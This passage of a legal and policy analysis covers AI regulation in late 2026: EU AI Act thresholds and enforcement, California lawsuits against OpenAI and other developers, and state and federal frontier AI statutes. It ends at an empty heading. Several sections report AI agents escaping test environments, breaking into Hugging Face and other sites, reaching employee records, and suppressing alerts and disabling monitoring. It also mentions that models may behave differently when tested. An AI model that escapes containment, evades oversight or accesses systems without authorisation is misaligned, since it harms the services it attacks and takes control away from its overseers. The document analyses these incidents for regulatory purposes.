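The 10^25 figure has not changed, but many more models now exceed it. When the negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, perhaps two models had passed it, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 by mid-2025, and the total must be well above that now. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. Many of these will be far from the most advanced of their time, so the fixed presumption increasingly covers models that fall short of the moving standard it was meant to represent. This makes the law stricter than intended for ordinary developers, while the leading ones remain covered.

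### What needed new legislation

The duties for high-risk systems, the part of the Act closest to the original neutral design, were the first to cause problems. They specify results, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies, where industry has strong influence. Critics had complained that this hands political choices about fairness and safety to private organisations, but delay was the more immediate problem. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

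This amending regulation belongs to the same package as the GDPR reform but was adopted separately. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for most high-risk systems would have applied. It postponed those duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission could not have moved these dates itself, because the Act's articles set them.

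The amendment also changed some of the Act's substance. Legislators narrowed the term "safety component", which could have made too many systems high-risk. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure it. The Commission gained a delegated power to limit the Act's duties where product safety law already protects people equally well.

The most visible addition is a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. Legislators added it after users of X used its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs on a large scale around the turn of the year. The original Act would have done little about such images, since its rule on deepfakes requires only a label, and a labelled image is still abusive.

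The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material. It treats purpose more carefully than the 2021 proposal did. A provider may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one made for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The seller of a holiday photo editor could therefore break the law if a simple request reliably undresses the people in a picture. A user breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. The ban on non-consensual images covers realistic depictions of identifiable people, not cartoons, and does not apply if the person has explicitly consented.

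| Matter | Who could change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "general-purpose AI model" and of modifying one | Commission, by guidelines | Numerical criteria, July 2025 |
| Practical content of the systemic-risk duties | Experts and the Commission, through the code of practice | Code published, July 2025 |
| The 10^25 FLOP threshold and Annex XIII | Commission, by delegated act | Threshold unchanged |
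| Dates for the high-risk duties | Parliament and Council | Postponed, July 2026 |
| Prohibited practices | Parliament and Council | Nudification ban added, July 2026 |
| The eight high-risk areas | Parliament and Council | Unchanged |

The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, although the code of practice was two months late. They kept to schedule partly because they apply to a few dozen companies, whereas the high-risk duties apply to thousands of companies and authorities in 27 countries. The powers to update the Act have mattered less than one might expect. Legislators had to act within two years because a deadline for standards was missed and a new kind of abuse emerged, and the Act had not delegated the power to deal with either.

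### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. It can demand information, obtain access to models, require a developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission, which has also opened a channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

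The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them and that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright.

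By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins during testing that later led the FTC to demand documents from them. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as an extreme measure (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

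It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's view that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use.

But the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their developer places them on the market. Another article exempts testing before release. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. Nobody intended these break-ins, so they do not seem to fit that definition. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that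 there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He traces the difficulty to the Act's origins as product legislation.

The answer may depend on which models took part. If a developer was testing a model version it already sold in the EU, the Commission can argue that the developer's duties never stopped. If the model had never left the company, the research exemption is much harder to overcome. Cornelißen writes that the Commission declined to comment on which versions are available in the EU. If the courts accept the Commission's reading, they will have stretched duties written for products to cover events inside a laboratory. Otherwise the incidents will fall outside the Act, much as general-purpose models would have fallen outside the 2021 proposal.

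The remedies are similarly limited, since a model that was never on the market cannot be withdrawn from it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has switched to a different model. He suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problems.

Duties to report incidents avoid some of these difficulties, because a regulator can check whether a report arrived. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, but the Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing'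 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not yet fined any developer of a general-purpose model or ordered a recall.

An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, argues that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, including how much computation they used, and that the EU needs the capacity to check them. In answer to a parliamentary question, the Commission said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That unit has to assess a growing number of models above the threshold, and the developers know far more about these models than its staff do.

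## General California law applied to frontier AI developers

California has a dispute similar to the one over whether the EU's AI Act covers tests inside a laboratory. Two groups of plaintiffs there have sued under laws that mention neither AI nor products. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits used the Unfair Competition Law to seek a halt to development at five companies. Four days later, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the same law and the Civil Code's public-nuisance sections, which date from 1872. No court ruled on either complaint in November, so much of what follows is allegation.

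### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own. The company meant to keep them in an isolated environment, but hundreds reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

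OpenAI has also admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint includes cases involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

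OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that most of the cases the company has identified were low in severity and had little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). This is compatible with the state's total of 80, which counts a trivial incident the same as the attack on Hugging Face.

### What California alleges

The state's case rests on decisions people at OpenAI made before the attack. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but the California Attorney General alleges that the company deliberately leaves them out or removes them while experimenting. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state therefore calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability matters because a developer could otherwise argue that nobody chose or expected what the agents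 did.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deception. The company had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, including a commitment to continuous monitoring in its Preparedness Framework (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). The complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

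*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details about all the incidents it knows of. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI maintains that it has been transparent and responsive.

### Three ways to break the Unfair Competition Law

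The Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Each adjective is a separate ground, so a plaintiff has to prove only one.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, which need not have anything to do with competition. The plaintiff "borrows" the other law and must still prove everything it requires. This could be difficult with California's computer crime statute, which punishes a person who knowingly enters a system without permission, because an AI agent is not a person and OpenAI says it did not know about the attack. Bot Mutiny reports that another nonprofit is suing OpenAI under that statute over the same break-in, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

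Courts disagree about when a practice is unfair to consumers. Some weigh the harm to the victims against the usefulness of the practice. Others require the plaintiff to show that the practice offends a policy set out in a specific statute, regulation or constitutional provision. Still others use the federal test, which requires a substantial, unavoidable and unjustified injury. In 1999 the California Supreme Court rejected the first approach as too vague for disputes between competitors, but has never chosen a test for consumer cases. If the judge weighs harm against usefulness, OpenAI can argue that developers need to test dangerous models to find out what they can do. Bonta can reply that testing them in a secure environment would have been just as useful.

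A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state does not have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on its statements or lost money. Fraud is probably the state's strongest ground, because a court can compare OpenAI's promises with its records, much as the FTC did with Workado's accuracy figure. The outcome will depend on the exact wording, since a court can check a promise of continuous monitoring, but a promise to test models "responsibly" is too vague to be false.

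California courts have long read "business practice" broadly, so applying it to internal testing would extend the law without reinterpreting it. The law's application does not depend on whether OpenAI had placed the models on the market, a difficult question for the European Commission, or on whether software is a product.

### Why the state did not sue under SB 53

SB 53, a California law written for companies like OpenAI, has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, among other duties. The caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code, and neither Boone nor Stanciuc lists a claim under SB 53.

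One possible reason is that SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation but does not expressly let a judge order a company to change its practices, which is what Bonta mainly wants. Its loss-of-control category also covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either at Hugging Face. The state could still rely on SB 53 under the "unlawful" ground if it proves that OpenAI did not follow its own framework.

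### What the state wants from OpenAI

Bonta is asking for an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and the surrender of profits from the practices he calls unlawful. In 2003 the California Supreme Court limited the surrender of profits under the Unfair Competition Law to money that a company had taken from the people it wronged. A law that took effect in 2024 widened the attorney general's power to claim profits.

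He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The statute does not define a violation, so the total depends heavily on what the judge counts:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for each defendant |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| An action by an agent in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600, by the state's estimate | $44 million |
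| A person who saw a misleading safety claim | 1 million (invented) | $2.5 billion |

Judges may set a lower amount per violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 per violation and counted individual marketing items, such as brochures, as violations.

### When a danger becomes a public nuisance

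The Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that harms health, offends the senses, or obstructs the use of property so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Courts also require the interference to be substantial, and unreasonable in that its harm outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct. Typical cases once involved foul smells and blocked roads. Since the 1990s, cities and states have brought nuisance claims over tobacco, guns, lead paint and opioids, with mixed results.

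Ten Californian cities and counties won a case against three companies that had sold lead paint or its ingredients. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the finding of public nuisance because the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies argued that the inside of a house is private. The court answered that housing is an essential community resource, much like water or electricity. It limited liability to homes built before 1951 because the evidence of promotion did not cover later ones. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

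Opioid cases under California law have had mixed results. In 2021 an Orange County judge ruled for four drug manufacturers, finding no evidence that misleading marketing had caused medically inappropriate prescriptions, and that appropriate ones were useful to patients. In 2022 a federal judge found the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for public nuisance in San Francisco because its pharmacists had filled a very large number of suspicious prescriptions without proper checks.

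Bonta's claim against OpenAI has a simpler chain of causation than any of these cases. Doctors stood between the drug manufacturers and the patients, whereas OpenAI itself ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Walgreens is the closest comparison, since the state also accuses OpenAI of handling something dangerous without adequate checks. The lead paint ruling helps the state argue that people depend on internet-connected computers as they do on housing.

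The state will find it harder to show an interference that still exists and affects a considerable number of people. Lead paint stays on the walls for decades, but the attack on Hugging Face ended within days. The state therefore relies on the danger of further attacks, and warns that any service with an internet connection could be at risk. OpenAI can point to its August statement, quoted in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026), that it was creating more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and monitoring its models' reasoning more closely. If those measures work, a judge may find nothing left to stop. If the judge treats the risk of an attack as itself a nuisance, the ruling will reinterpret the statute's old wording, which could then cover other risky research as well.

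The Florida Attorney General's suit also seeks abatement of a public nuisance. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI when California filed, but their cases concern what ChatGPT told its users.

### The suit to halt development

On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the aim as ending development of systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. The plaintiffs rely only on the Unfair Competition Law and want an injunction. Private plaintiffs cannot collect penalties under that law. They would struggle to use public nuisance law, because a private person can sue under it only over a special harm of their own.

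Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* challenges a business practice, the continued building of more capable systems by companies that know they cannot control them. It alleges that these systems are "already autonomously breaking the law". Its examples include an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and access to Georgia vote-count data behind a paywall. The systems in these examples came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the plaintiffs need other evidence against the remaining companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of BBC reporting, Anthropic, Meta and Google have each said that their models staged attacks similar to the one on Hugging Face.

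Much of the complaint consists of the defendants' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements help prove that the companies knew of the danger. They do not prove that developing the models is unlawful, and they weaken any claim of fraud, because it is hard to argue that a company hid a risk it publicly warned about. The plaintiffs therefore depend more than Bonta does on the disputed "unfair" ground, or on finding another law whose violation they can borrow.

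Before a court considers any of this, the nonprofits must show standing, the right to bring the case. Anyone could once sue under the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. In 2004 voters limited private suits to people who have lost money or property as a result of the practice they challenge. The attorney general does not have to meet this condition.

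An organisation can meet the Unfair Competition Law's requirement of lost money or property without having bought anything. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours helping members deal with one of Aetna's policies. The work must serve a mission that the organisation already had, and work on the lawsuit does not count. A child-safety group that moved staff from other projects to respond to AI incidents could qualify. A group founded to campaign about AI may find it harder to show that it diverted anything. The plaintiff's costs must also result from the defendant's practice, and fear of a future catastrophe is not a loss of money.

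### Whether judges should decide

OpenAI has answered California mainly in the press. Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". A common practice can still be unlawful, but its being common may affect how a judge views the penalties and which safeguards seem feasible. Johnson notes that evaluators at the nonprofit METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. OpenAI has a more serious argument that, because much of the case against it comes from its own reports, the suit may lead companies to publish less. The state's best reply is that subpoenas are meant to obtain the facts whether or not a company volunteers them.

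Supporters of using general law can say that these cases need no new principle, since a business that runs a dangerous experiment normally has to contain it. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying that AI tools "must be developed and designed safely". Existing law also let the state sue four months after the attack, while Congress was still debating its bills.

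Developers are likely to answer that legislators have already considered the matter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and California then adopted SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. Clear legislative permission is a defence under the Unfair Competition Law, but the California Supreme Court has held that legislators do not permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it. SB 53 does not permit developers to test models without adequate containment.

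Another objection is that judges, who decide Unfair Competition Law cases without juries, may decline to grant relief that would require them to do an agency's work or settle complex economic policy. This doctrine is a much greater threat to the nonprofits' suit than to Bonta's. A judge who finds that OpenAI broke its promises can order it to keep them, using the company's own framework as a starting point. The injunction would still need to be specific, or it could fail for vagueness, as the FTC's order against LabMD did.

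To halt development, a judge would have to decide which models are too capable, weigh the risk of catastrophe against medical and economic benefits, and state what evidence would end the halt. The companies could also move the work to another state or country. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October, so a pause is technically possible. But OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume, and the Unfair Competition Law contains no test a court could use to decide that.

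## How the first frontier AI statutes are drafted

California's attorney general used general laws against OpenAI even though the state had a statute written for frontier developers, SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law. Three bills in Congress would go further. The California and New York statutes are technology-specific because they define the models they cover by the amount of computation used in training, so they could become outdated as the autodialer definition did.

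### Who the state laws cover

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. "Foundation model" means roughly what "general-purpose AI model" means in the EU, but California's threshold is ten times the EU's 10^25. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10^26 to decide which developers had to report to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

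A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained, and in October 2025 only a few models exceeded the computation threshold.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original act covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. The amendment adopted California's definition of a frontier model. It also defined large developers by revenue instead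 of computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Because the definition of a large frontier developer includes a revenue test, a laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without ever meeting the definition. It would still have to report serious incidents, publish basic facts about any model it released and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in both states the penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large frontier developers. California could try to enforce the duties through the "unlawful" ground of its Unfair Competition Law, because SB 53 leaves other state law in place.

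### Catastrophes and incidents

Both acts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
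- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This part of the law describes effects, so it should last longer than the computation threshold, but it still leaves room for dispute. If a model's agents caused $200 million of damage at each of six companies over six weeks, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were six separate incidents. "Meaningful" oversight may also cause trouble, as it did under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a developer could cite an employee's glance at the agents' logs as oversight.

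Developers must report any "critical safety incident". The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters) and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore have no duty to report it under this definition until somebody was hurt, by which time the model might be running in another country.

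The remaining category does not require an injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It might cover agents that suppress alerts inside a company, as OpenAI's agents were able to do, if the state can show both deception and increased risk.

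### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must address ten matters, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards for such a model, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and their results.

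| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each matter | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" each matter |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
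| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.002 per cent for one with $50 billion in revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the larger company could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

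California follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned. Companies design their own safety practices, and officials check what the companies disclose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this in *Trust but Verify* as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to detailed rules, and add that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The statute, SB 53, relies more on trust than on verification. Legislators removed an earlier version's requirement for independent audits from 2030, and the statute gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model.

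### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three federal bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | What triggers its duties | Main duties | Who keeps the requirements current |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | The developer's size, in the July version | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Mainly the developers and independent verifiers |
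| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Release of an advanced model | Approval before release, with independent verifiers | The regulator, as it decides on each model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Government testing, government safety standards and liability to third parties | The regulator, by setting standards and limits |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would grant the widest power to update. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department agency that tests models, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release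 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "built to adapt as the technology changes" but gives no figure for what counts as a frontier model.

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 copied much of its drafting from California's SB 53, including most of the definition of catastrophic risk and its exclusions (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It proposed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Trahan's office, so a developer that filed a report 30 days late could have owed $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The bill's duties varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and her Republican partner Jay Obernolte has not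 formally joined the new version.

The bills also differ over who should examine the models. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, argued in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI, and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers can. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar proposal from OpenAI, suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent than an industry of assessors built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. It also warned that a federal test binds companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to carry it out. CAISI's appropriation was $15 million a year when the sponsors of an earlier draft proposed raising it to $100 million, according to a June explanation from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

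Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have not yet introduced their bill.

### What the threshold counts

For most of the past decade, developers of language models used nearly all their training computation on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They now use much more than before on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented figures suggesting that it had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

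California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and developers must count any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification along with the original training run. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a model and 5 × 10^25 to train it further, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. It would not be covered if the threshold counted only pretraining.

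The company could instead make two specialised versions of the same pretrained model, one for coding and one for biology, each with 3 × 10^25 FLOP of further training. It would use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in all, but neither version would exceed 9 × 10^25. Because the definition applies to each model separately, the company could sell both without triggering the act.

| Model in the example | Pretraining | Later training | Total | Frontier model? |
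|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single large model | 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Coding version | 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Biology version | 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Distilled model | 2 × 10^24 | None | 2 × 10^24 | No |

The last row shows the more serious gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model can acquire much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models distilled from its R1 model and reported that two of them matched OpenAI's o1-mini. Even if the distilled model in the example were as capable as the large one, it would count as using only 2 per cent of the threshold, because the definition doesn't include the computation used to train the large model.

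Under SB 53, a company that made both a large model and a small one would need a framework for the large one but could release the small one without a transparency report. Another company that made the small model by collecting answers from the large one would have no obligations under the act. The legislature acknowledges in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require more legislation.

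The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act partly addressed this problem by also covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The clause disappeared when legislators adopted California's definition. It would probably not have covered the model in the example anyway. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 2 × 10^24 operations take about 1.4 million chip-hours, which cost about $3 million at $2 an hour.

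### Capability that comes after training

A model can also become more capable without further training if it uses more computation to answer each question. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on its benchmark of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7 per cent at a lower computation setting and 87.5 per cent when it used about 172 times as much computation per puzzle. SB 53 does not count the computation a model uses to answer questions, so a model below the threshold could outperform one above it if it used enough computation.

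Groups of agents raise a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 agents attack a power company, and 100 of them run on a frontier model and direct the other 900, which run on a small model. The attack could fall within the definition of catastrophic risk, because the frontier model contributed materially. If all 1,000 ran on the small model, the act would not cover the damage, however large it was. The act requires a developer to publish a framework covering its frontier models, but does not separately require the developer to assess what many copies can do together.

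SB 53 deals with internal use better than the EU's AI Act, whose application to unreleased models is uncertain. A large frontier developer must review its safeguards before using a frontier model extensively inside the company, and its framework must cover the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months. It may choose another reasonable schedule in California but needs the state office's agreement in New York.

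The public sees little of this because the summaries are confidential and a developer must publish a transparency report only once it makes the model available to others. A company that kept its best model for its own research could use it for a year without publishing anything about its test results.

### The case for and against counting computation

Developers can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, and they can't easily disguise it by changing the product's description. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that these features make training computation a good first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but that it should not determine which safeguards those models need. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy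 Working Group* (2025) similarly argues that thresholds keep rules proportionate and narrow.

Governor Newsom objected to this filter when he vetoed California's 2024 bill, which used the 10^26 figure and a cost threshold. He warned that smaller, specialised models could be equally or more dangerous, and that focusing on the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research laboratory, argued the same year that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

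Algorithmic improvement is one reason to expect any fixed computation threshold to become obsolete. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. If that trend continued, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, after three halvings. The Institute for Law & AI adds two further reasons, distillation and the growing use of computation when models are run. In 2025 it nevertheless preferred computation, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer.

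Meanwhile, the threshold will cover many more models. Kumar and Manning, who made the forecast for the EU's threshold, expected 45 to 148 models to exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. This kind of ageing does less harm in California and New York than in the EU, because the $500 million revenue test limits the strictest duties to a few rich companies. The revenue test does not address the opposite problem of capable models that stay below the threshold.

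### Other triggers

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the law should regulate the company instead of the model. It could apply to companies whose annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold, for example $1 billion. The duties would then cover everything the company did, including distilled models, internal use and agents that work together, and nobody would need to count the operations in each training run. A spending threshold would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model from someone else's, and it might cover a large company whose AI research posed little risk.

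Michigan's House Bill 4668 takes a similar approach. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* reports that it would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. A company that spent $120 million in total and $6 million on its largest model would be covered in Michigan. At the prices above, $6 million buys roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far below California's threshold.

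A third option is to measure capability directly, for instance by testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Capability is closest to what legislators care about, but a developer learns the result only after training, tests become outdated as models improve, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. SB 53 uses the computation figure to determine which models are covered, and the developer's own capability thresholds then determine which safeguards those models need.

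Legislators can also combine several triggers, which narrows a law if they are joined by "and" and widens it if they are joined by "or". Both states require 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue for most duties. A definition that covered models above 10^26 FLOP, models distilled from them, or any model of a company that spent $1 billion a year on AI research would catch all four models in the example if the company was large enough. It would also be more complicated to apply, and California has told its officials to prefer simple definitions.

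### Ways to update the law

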